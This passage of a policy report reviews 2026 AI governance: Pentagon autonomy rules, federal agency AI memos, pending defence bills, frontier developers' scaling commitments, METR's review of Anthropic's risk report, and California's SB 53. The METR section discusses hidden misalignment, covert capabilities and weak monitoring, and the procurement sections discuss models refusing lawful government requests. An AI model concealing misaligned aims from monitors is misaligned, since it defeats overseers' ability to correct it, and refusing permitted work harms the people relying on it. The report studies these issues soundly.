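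The directive goes beyond existing law. Without it, a programme manager could lawfully skip much of what it requires and field weapons that it forbids. But everyone who applies the directive works for the government, and even the working group that advises the reviewers may include only federal employees and serving members of the military.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need" if any of the reviewing officials requests it. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. A waiver covers only the review, so the weapon should still allow appropriate human judgment, but the reviewing officials will not have verified that it does.

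Congress has made the process somewhat more visible, as Basumallik and colleagues explain. The fiscal 2024 defence act requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The 2025 act requires annual reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 act requires written notice within 30 days of any waiver, stating the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. The notice must be unclassified, though the department may put some details in a classified annex. None of these requirements gives the committees a veto, and they may learn of a waiver only after soldiers have the weapon.

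Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 congressional research report according to which no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review, seven years after the Pentagon introduced it. When civil society groups asked about this in January 2023, an official would not comment on individual systems. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether no weapon had needed the review, officials had carried it out in secret, or officials had ignored the requirement.

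### The 2026 update

The update that President Trump ordered in June was due by 3 September 2026 and was still pending when Tan wrote about it in late July. Earlier in July, Warren had asked Hegseth whether he planned to change the directive and how the department decides what level of judgment is "appropriate". The deadline has now passed, so anyone relying on the details above should check the date on the department's current copy.

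A practical disadvantage of directives is that the Pentagon can change them without a public vote. A supplier whose contract refers to "Department policy" may therefore have to keep checking what that policy is.

### Civilian agencies and the duty to stop

Civilian agencies got their rules from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Its memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, replaced a Biden-era memo and set minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memorandum did not cover national security systems.

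Suppose a benefits agency used a model to decide which disability claims looked fraudulent, and stopped payments on those claims. M-25-21 required the agency to test the model before deploying it, assess its likely impact and monitor it afterwards. The agency also had to train the staff who used the model, keep suitable human oversight, seek feedback from users and the public, and give claimants a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to put these practices in place and document them, and had to safely stop any high-impact use that did not comply.

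The duty to stop using a system is unusual. Directive 3000.09 bars officials from fielding a weapon that fails the review, but few AI policies specify what must happen to a system that is already in use. In the benefits example, switching off the model would protect the next claimant, which reprimanding the manager wouldn't do.

The agency decides whether it has complied. Its chief AI officer could waive a practice for a particular use after finding in writing that the practice would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer had to track the waivers, report them to OMB and publish summaries. A claimant who thought the model did not comply could complain to the agency or to Congress, but would normally need other law, such as the constitutional right to due process, to get a court to intervene.

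Agencies' annual inventories of their AI uses offer some evidence of compliance. In January 2026, WIRED reported that the Department of Homeland Security had listed Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app for immigration agents, as both high-impact and deployed. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, one of the agencies using the app, was already scanning people's faces with it but was still working on its monitoring and had not completed the impact assessment. This wasn't necessarily a breach, because the one-year deadline was still more than two months away.

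One app doesn't show how agencies behave in general, but public reporting did let outsiders compare the agency's own entry with the practices it was supposed to follow. Such reporting has limits, because an agency that wrongly classified a use as low-impact would have had much less to disclose.

### Orders to remove suppliers' limits

Some directives tell officials to remove restrictions set by suppliers. The Pentagon's AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026 requires "any lawful use" terms in all AI service contracts within 180 days, by 8 July. Tillipman points out that the memo also tells the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". She thinks this can cover technical safeguards as well as contract terms. If so, a supplier could agree to every contract term the Pentagon asked for and still not meet this requirement, because its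 model's training made it refuse lawful requests.

The memo's reason for accepting this risk is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Whether that is true depends heavily on the use. A slow start on translating maintenance manuals loses time, and an imperfect model would do little harm there. An error in a system that picks targets could kill people, so the argument for speed would have to be much stronger.

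No supplier had to obey the memo, but it changed the negotiations. A contracting official who might have accepted a ban on some lawful use could now truthfully reply that the Secretary had forbidden such bans. Outsiders can't sue over the memo, but that doesn't weaken it, because the people who issued it want it enforced and have authority over those who must carry it out.

The leadership still had room to compromise. When the department accepted OpenAI's sentence about commercial data in March, it may have thought that the words "all lawful purposes" elsewhere in the contract satisfied the memo, or it may have made an exception, as the issuer of a directive usually can.

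The Pentagon announced its eight agreements for classified networks on 1 May, more than two months before the deadline. The companies Warren lists include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. So the policy had succeeded with most of the leading American suppliers. These agreements don't show whether officials also amended every older AI contract in time, including small, unreported ones.

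The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, proposed something similar for civilian agencies. Its draft clause, which Tillipman described in March 2026, would require terms that permit use for "any lawful" government purpose. It would also bar AI systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". For example, if a parks agency wanted a model to follow individual visitors through camera footage, and this was lawful, the model could not refuse because of its developer's rule against tracking people without their consent.

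Unlike the Pentagon memo, a clause of this kind would bind the supplier directly once it was in a signed contract, but it binds nobody as a draft. The wording would also be hard to apply, because models refuse for many reasons, including a lack of information and a mistaken belief that a request is dangerous. If a model won't estimate a visitor's age from a blurry image, the agency may interpret the refusal as a discretionary policy, while the developer considers it a limit on what the model can do reliably.

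### From the 2024 framework to the 2026 memorandum

Presidents have also issued directives on AI for the military and the intelligence agencies. In October 2024 the Biden administration published a framework for AI in national security, with a list of prohibited uses. Some prohibitions deferred to existing law, such as the ban on using AI to "unlawfully" suppress free speech. Others didn't depend on the law. Agencies could not use AI to infer a person's religion, ethnicity or political identity from biometric data alone, or to remove the human from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

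President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, has a different emphasis. Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, presented it as an order to speed up adoption. Basumallik and colleagues note that it gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their procurement so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. Having several vendors would also make any one vendor's refusal less of a problem for the government.

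The 2026 memorandum bans only surveillance that is "unauthorized or unlawful", so it forbids nothing that other rules don't already forbid. For example, an analyst with lawful access to a camera feed might use a model to guess from people's faces which of them are Muslim. The 2024 list would forbid this even if no other rule did, while the 2026 ban would apply only if another rule already made the analysis unlawful or unauthorised.

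Nothing prevented a president from dropping the 2024 list, whether or not it formally survives beside the new memorandum. Few officials would argue for letting software start a nuclear war, but the list's rule against it rests on one president's signature, and a later president can revoke it.

### What would change if Congress wrote the rules?

In April 2026 Axios described Congress as far from passing any limits on military AI, although advocates had hopes for the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version for fiscal 2027 that contained such limits. The vote was 18 to 9, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). The limits came largely from two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Arms Control Association reports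 that the committee's Republican majority accepted them into the base text.

The committee's text would turn the directive's human-judgment standard and its existing review process into law. It would also require features that the directive leaves more open:

- Operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and stop it, with a fail-safe way to take manual control.
- Systems must give their controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.
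- The department must keep a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- Nobody may use AI or autonomy for a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

The target records could matter most for verification. At present, an inspector examining a strike on the wrong building may have only the approving officer's recollection. With the records, the inspector could find out whether the system had confused the building with a barracks or used an old map. If the records also included when the officer approved the target, the inspector could see whether anyone had spent more than a few seconds reviewing it.

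The nuclear ban is the clearest of these provisions because it does not depend on what is "appropriate", but it is narrow. The committee did not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, so the military could let a model choose which missile silos to strike as long as a person made the decision to launch.

| Question | Directive 3000.09 alone | If the committee's text became law |
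|---|---|---|
| What does it forbid that other rules allow? | Fielding certain autonomous weapons without senior review | The same, plus weapons without the required controls and records, and launch decisions by AI |
| Who defines its terms? | The Pentagon | Congress in part, though the Pentagon would still judge what is "appropriate" for each weapon |
| Who can verify compliance? | The Pentagon, with some reports to Congress | The same bodies, with better records to examine |
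| What follows a breach? | Discipline inside the department | Also a violation of law, which Congress could answer with hearings or funding cuts |
| Who can rewrite it? | The department or the president | Congress, normally with the president's signature |

Turning a directive into a statute would mainly change who can rewrite its rules. An administration could still interpret them loosely, but it would need votes in both chambers of Congress to delete one. Remedies would improve less, because a statute doesn't automatically let outsiders sue. Someone whose house a drone destroyed abroad would face serious obstacles in an American court even if the Pentagon had plainly broken the law.

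The committee's text would also leave the Pentagon considerable discretion. It requires weapons to comply with "Department of Defense policy", among other things, and that policy can change without any change to the statute. The text does not ban autonomous weapons, and it urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The Arms Control Association finds it less specific on domestic surveillance than other Democratic senators' proposals.

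Related bills show how hard it is to make the human-judgment standard more precise. A bill from Coons (U.S. Senate, 2026) would define "appropriate levels of human judgment" as two levels. Level 1 covers weapons that pose little or no risk to human life or safety if they fail, and Level 2 covers those that pose moderate to high risk. These definitions usefully grade the weapon's danger, but they don't describe what the human has to do.

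S. 4682, another Senate bill (published on GovInfo), requires supervision and a means to intervene, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". The second qualifier makes the required supervision depend on the choice of design. A manufacturer could design a drone that loses radio contact after launch, then argue that supervision isn't appropriate for it. The Pentagon might be right to accept this argument for some weapons, because an enemy can jam a radio link.

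Someone also has to do the checking, and the committee would give much of that job to the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office would lose two-thirds of its budget under the department's 2027 request. The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), a bill from Senator Mark Kelly, would require the director to publish testing standards, including benchmarks for reliability and for how well people and machines work together. It would also require twice-yearly reports to Congress on autonomous weapons in development or in the field. The committee adopted substantial parts of Kelly's bill.

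Statutory duties can be hard to verify too. The 2026 defence act required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by 1 April. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign of it by the end of June, though the department didn't have to announce it. The act also requires a standard way of assessing the department's AI models, but the assessments of major systems aren't due until January 2028. They will cover only systems with at least 500 users a year, which could exclude a powerful targeting tool with forty users.

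### Where the bill stands

The committee's bill, S. 4784, stalled in the full Senate. A motion to move towards debate failed on 14 July by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 in favour it needed (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing a bill passed by the full House with one passed only by the Senate committee. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include strong limits.

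In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still referred to the defence policy bill by its Senate number, which suggests that the two chambers had not agreed on a final text. So the bill had apparently not become law by the start of December, but Congress often finishes it in the last weeks of the year.

The final wording may also differ from the Senate committee's. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*, an early subcommittee draft, has a section on reporting AI incidents and another on updating the policy on autonomous systems. If Congress adopted the House approach and only told the Pentagon to update its policy, the Pentagon would still decide what the policy says.

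The Senate committee wants to create a command for robotic and autonomous systems by statute, but the Pentagon can reorganise without waiting for the bill. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn, and two months later an internal memo set deadlines for establishing it, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

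## Responsible scaling commitments

Responsible scaling commitments are conditional promises, which people in AI safety often call "if-then commitments". For example, if a model becomes able to help an amateur make a biological weapon, the developer will apply stated safeguards, or hold the model back until they are ready. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes an early description in which the developer adds that "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development".

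The developer that makes such a promise also judges whether it has kept it. Suppose a developer promises in 2024 not to release any model that can pass a certain biology exam unless its filters block 99% of dangerous requests. In 2026 a new model passes the exam, the filters block 96%, and a rival is about to launch. The developer could wait, or it could conclude that the exam was a poor test of danger, that 96% is enough, or that the rule needs updating. Any of these conclusions might be correct, but the people deciding are the ones who would lose money by waiting. The promise can end up allowing whatever the developer later judges acceptable, just as the stadium's privacy-policy clause allowed whatever the stadium wanted.

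### Anthropic's policy since 2023

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had issued nine versions by July 2026. Two offices matter for reading them: the responsible scaling officer, who is the employee in charge of the policy, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees that elects part of Anthropic's board.

| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 (from October 2024) | Versions 3.0 to 3.4 (from February 2026) |
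|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds? | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who decides whether a model has met them? | Anthropic, with tests it specified in advance | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, from an internal report | The same two people, from a risk report that Anthropic also publishes |
| What must follow? | The safeguards for the next level, or a pause | The required safeguards, or no training or deployment | A published account of the risk, with a delay only in certain competitive situations |
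| Who approves changes? | The board, after consulting the Trust | The same | The same |

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) defined "AI Safety Levels", each a set of safeguards for models of a given capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic defined the second and third levels in detail but deliberately left the fourth and later ones mostly blank, so the promise to pause was less firm for more dangerous models.

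A year later, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance, and its page of policy updates lists four small lapses from that first year (Anthropic 2026). One round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline. Another was not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required to cover a sixfold scale-up of the model. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, which seems fair, but it dealt with the two described here partly by changing the rules. Version 2.0 extended the deadline to six months and replaced the sixfold margin with a general duty to estimate how further scaling would affect the results.

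Something similar happened in May 2025, the month Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards. Version 2.2 narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who steals a model. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people misusing a model, and that a theft by one employee would add little to that. This may be right, but Anthropic itself decided what the standard required in the same month it had to meet it.

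Some revisions loosened the policy, but version 3.2 let the Trust demand an outside review of a risk report, by reviewers the Trust must approve. Anthropic also publishes a changelog and, for most versions, a marked-up comparison with the previous text, so outsiders can spot its revisions more easily than they could spot OpenAI's unannounced deletion of its ban on military use.

### The change of February 2026

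Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Until then, Anthropic had committed to safeguards that would reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The more demanding standards are among the industry recommendations, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision, states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic's own plans come largely from a separate roadmap, whose goals are "not hard commitments".

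A duty to delay survives in an appendix, which covers three situations:

- Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until it matches their overall protection.
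- A competitor has adopted a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

Suppose Anthropic and a rival are two months apart, both are close to a model that could automate AI research, and the rival has weak safeguards. Anthropic has no clear lead, so the first situation doesn't apply. The rival can't make the safety argument, so the second doesn't apply either. The appendix therefore doesn't require a delay in the race that people who worry about AI most often describe. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but the decision would be entirely its own.

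The omission is deliberate. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes in the same passage that this situation "has not yet arisen", which means it withdrew the promise before anything had tested it.

In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons. First, tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Second, Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments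 to act, but the American government had turned towards competitiveness instead. Third, one company might not be able to implement the safeguards for the higher levels alone. A RAND report on protecting model weights described its top security standard as "currently not possible" and said that meeting it would probably require help from the national security community.

Anthropic could have kept the pledge by defining the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit. It deserves some credit for that, since outsiders would have found a meaningless threshold much harder to spot than an open retreat from the pledge.

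These reasons don't all support the same conclusion. Under the original policy, the company was supposed to stop if it couldn't build the safeguards alone. Only the argument about competitors explains why stopping would be a mistake. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the company no longer wanted to tie itself to the mast, but the purpose of such a commitment is to hold even after the company changes its mind.

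Critics objected most strongly to the broken promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that many people had relied on the earlier commitments when making important decisions, and that Anthropic can change the new ones at any time. An engineer who turned down a job at another laboratory in 2024 because Anthropic had promised to stop if necessary can't undo that decision. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf instead criticizes the policies themselves. She thinks they always focused too much on distant catastrophes and too little on present harms, such as ordinary chatbot errors, and that the company was now dropping a "veneer of safety".

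LessWrong commenters disagree about how unconditional the old promise was. One side points out that early writing on if-then commitments discussed escape clauses and predicted that the commitments would work mainly by influencing policy. The other side replies that it would be odd to read "we will delay" as "we will delay unless others don't". Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy gives the first side some support. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. Few readers would have taken this footnote to be the main rule, but the main rule has been close to it since February.

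### When does progress count as having doubled?

The threshold for automated AI research shows how much can depend on a definition. Since version 3.4, a model crosses it if it could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost, or if AI could plausibly be responsible for doubling the rate of progress in a way that seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

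Gains multiply from year to year, so doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly gain. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold (3 × 3). At double the rate, a developer would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

The doubling has to hold against two baselines: the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI was helping much. Suppose a chip shortage would have slowed progress without AI from a ninefold gain a year to a threefold one, and AI tools bring it back up to ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate compared with what would have happened, because it produces in one year what would have taken two years of threefold gains. But progress is no faster than before the shortage, so the model hasn't crossed the threshold. Anthropic explicitly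 settled this point on 8 July 2026, reasoning that the trend may continue unchanged if other things keep slowing progress down as fast as AI speeds it up.

That is defensible if the aim is to detect runaway acceleration, but it also means a laboratory where AI does most of the research could remain below the threshold for years. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

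### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's policy is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. Both companies revise their policies, so the 2025 versions compared here may differ from the current ones.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Four, for two kinds of chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems and automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | "Critical capability levels" for several kinds of misuse and for deceptive behaviour |
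| Who decides? | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group, though the board can reverse it | An internal governance body |
| What follows? | A risk report and a decision | Safeguards before release at "High", and during development as well at "Critical" | A written safety case before general release, and possibly a halt |
| Effect of less careful rivals | No unilateral duty to meet the industry-wide standards | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, on conditions | Google may make its own compliance depend on what others adopt |

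All three companies set their own thresholds, judge their own models and can rewrite the document without anyone else's consent.

OpenAI's clause on rivals is the most detailed. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements for that kind of risk. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. For example, if a rival released a model that would explain how to attack a power grid, with no filter, OpenAI could argue that attackers will just use that model, so its own strict filter inconveniences security researchers without protecting anyone. OpenAI could then loosen its filter, but it couldn't remove it.

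The condition about staying ahead of the rival sets a minimum that depends on the least careful developer. If the rival's filter stops 10% of attacks, one that stops 15% would satisfy this condition. Any stricter limit has to come from the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI assesses itself. The duty to announce the change is still valuable because it gives critics a dated decision to dispute. Google DeepMind's 2025 wording is looser. The company warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, without specifying how many or how similar.

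### What METR could see, and what it could compel

METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. In October 2026 it reviewed the section of Anthropic's August risk report on misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its argument into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe hidden misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". If such misalignment existed, Anthropic thought its other protections were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. So its case depends heavily on the models being either harmless or not very good at hiding misalignment.

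Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. That reason is not very reassuring, since Anthropic is working hard to make its models more capable. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

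The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, in what they describe as a relatively lightweight review. Access to that version still mattered, because examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say its comments changed none of their conclusions. When a company allows a harsh verdict to appear, that is good evidence of its openness on that occasion but weaker evidence about reviews in general, because nobody can count the reviews that companies stop.

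METR's review could not compel Anthropic to do anything, including delay a release, provide more documents or reply. Under the policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer make "the ultimate determination" about whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to deploy. A report needs approval from the board and the Trust only if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk other developers already create. The policy also describes a fuller outside review, but it too produces only a commentary. Anthropic must commission this fuller review if the Trust asks for it, or if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public report has significant redactions.

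METR soon got much better access. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that it was giving six METR staff company laptops, desks, and nearly the same internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. It also said it would have no veto over the analysis they publish. In the first results, published three weeks later as *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low in July, but thought it "plausible" that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

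Under version 1.0 of the policy, published in 2023, a finding like that might have started an argument about a pause. Under the current policy, the duties attached to the automated-research threshold begin when Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed it, and an evaluator's doubt doesn't trigger them. Two weeks after METR's review, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The review may have contributed to Anthropic's decision to do so.

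Anthropic also kept the right to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a real concern, and METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and describe which kinds of evidence were missing. But outsiders have to take those conclusions largely on trust, and METR found that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public now relies on the evaluator's judgement as well as the company's, which is an improvement because METR earns nothing from the release of a model.

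### Scoring companies on their promises to the White House

Responsible scaling policies are only a few years old and no company has yet faced a clear test of one, so they provide little evidence about whether companies keep voluntary promises. There is more evidence from an older set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023, such as testing models before release, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated content. Sixteen companies had signed them by mid-2024.

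Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and graded all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%. The average was a little above half. The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced models, and each scored at least 60%. Companies scored worst on securing model weights, where eleven received zero.

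A zero here means the company published nothing that earned a point. A company with excellent security that disclosed nothing about it would get the same score as one that left its model weights unprotected. Security is also the area where silence is easiest to justify, since a detailed description of the defenses helps attackers. So the scores measure how well outsiders can confirm that a promise was kept, not whether it was. Wang and colleagues write that the companies' actual conduct "remains highly uncertain based on public information".

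They blame much of the uncertainty on the design of the commitments. The wording was often vague, so it was unclear what companies had to do, and nobody set up a way to monitor them or inform the public. Apple's low score may partly reflect the design. It signed a year after the first companies, and commitments written with chatbot developers in mind probably suited it less well.

The spread of scores counts against the view that companies sign voluntary promises and then ignore them entirely. If they did, the scores would presumably cluster near the bottom. But the Forum's members were already publishing safety research and test results before they signed anything, and the study can't separate what they did because of the promise from what they would have done anyway.

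Outside groups have continued to grade AI companies. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked more with outside testers, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral objected that the method penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. Like the White House scores, these grades depend on what the graders chose to count.

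### Are unilateral promises worth anything?

The case against responsible scaling commitments is mostly financial. As an invented example, suppose a developer earns $3 billion a month from its best model, and expects to lose a third of that for six months if it holds back the next one until a safeguard is ready. Waiting would cost it $6 billion. If breaking its promise would cost $500 million in lost customers and staff, keeping the promise is twelve times as expensive as breaking it. The developer can also usually avoid even the appearance of a breach by amending the policy first. The cost of waiting rises with a developer's revenue, and the developer bears it just when the model is most valuable. The same promise was much cheaper to keep in 2023, when AI companies earned far less.

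Rivals can make the same calculation. If they expect the promise not to hold, they have no reason to slow down in response, and the promise loses the influence on the industry that was supposed to justify it. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* adds that looser commitments speed up development, which makes the next developer more afraid of falling behind and more willing to loosen its own commitments.

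Anthropic concludes that promises should depend on what competitors do. But someone has to check whether the condition is met. Anthropic would have to know how strong its rivals' unreleased models are and how well the rivals protect them, and it acknowledges in its policy that it often won't have enough information. A company that is unsure whether it leads by two months or eight, and that would lose billions if it led by eight, will find it easy to believe its lead is the smaller one.

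Defenders of revisable commitments can reply that a promise may change a company's behavior long before anyone has to decide whether to pause. Anthropic reports that it developed its classifiers for blocking requests about biological weapons to meet its own third-level standard, and that some other companies have since built similar ones. The cost turned out to be reasonable. In terms of the example above, a promise can work well when keeping it costs $50 million, even if the company would abandon it at $6 billion.

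Commitments also create routines that are awkward to dismantle. Anthropic must show unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, including to an executive who doesn't answer to the responsible scaling officer, and the board gets a quarterly summary. An outside firm checks about once a year whether the company has followed its own procedures. Suppose an engineer notices that a new model has been running experiments unsupervised for two months and that no published analysis covers it. The policy gives her a thirty-day deadline to point to and a channel for reporting that the company missed it, but no power to make the company stop using the model.

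The written record helps outsiders as well. Nobody could have accused Anthropic of abandoning its promise to pause if it had never published one.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic went public, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, led the release of *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It charges that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first", that it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and that it "is not a safe AI company". The early signatories included the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) also points out an entrepreneur who campaigns for faster AI development under the pen name Beff Jezos, so the signatories don't share one view of what Anthropic should do instead. At least one signatory, Igor Babuschkin, runs an AI company and co-founded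 xAI.

The charge that Anthropic's pledges are weaker is correct, but "quietly" is unfair to the February change, which Anthropic announced in a long post explaining its reasons. The word better fits some of the smaller revisions, such as the narrower protection against insiders, which Anthropic made by amending a footnote, though it also listed that revision in its changelog.

Investors don't seem to have minded the broken pledge. According to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week, while the share sale raised over $81 billion, a record, and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The broken pledge may do more harm to Anthropic's hiring, because several prominent safety researchers signed the statement and Anthropic has long recruited people on its reputation as the careful lab.

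Amodei had already answered much of the charge in October. Nathan Calvin, a critic who works on AI policy, had listed the loss of the unilateral commitments among the reasons to doubt the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Mowshowitz (2026), the newsletter writer earlier called thezvi, reports that Amodei defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility and admitted that the company could have handled some other matters better. He also listed costly decisions Anthropic had made, including supporting California's AI safety law, applying strict biological filters, delaying its Mythos model and clashing with the Pentagon. These decisions are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety. But its scaling policy didn't require most of them, so they give more reason to trust Anthropic's judgement than to trust its promises.

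Twelve days after the statement, Amodei defended Anthropic's strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that a careful developer at the front of the field can pull the others towards better practices, but admits that being in front also speeds the field up. He still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. He now wants legislation with speed limits that apply to every frontier developer, which amounts to agreeing with the critics that one company's promise isn't enough.

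In the same essay, he announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Nine months earlier, the company had given up its promise to pause unilaterally. It may have been applying its commitment for times when it is clearly in the lead, or using the discretion the policy leaves it. In either case, Anthropic also decides when the releases resume.

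## Laws that penalise breaking a published AI commitment

Legislators can make up for the weakness of such promises by penalising companies that break them, which leaves each company to write its own rule, or by forbidding a use directly, regardless of what companies have promised. California and New York have taken the first approach for the most advanced models, and the European Union has taken the second for a short list of practices.

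### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue.

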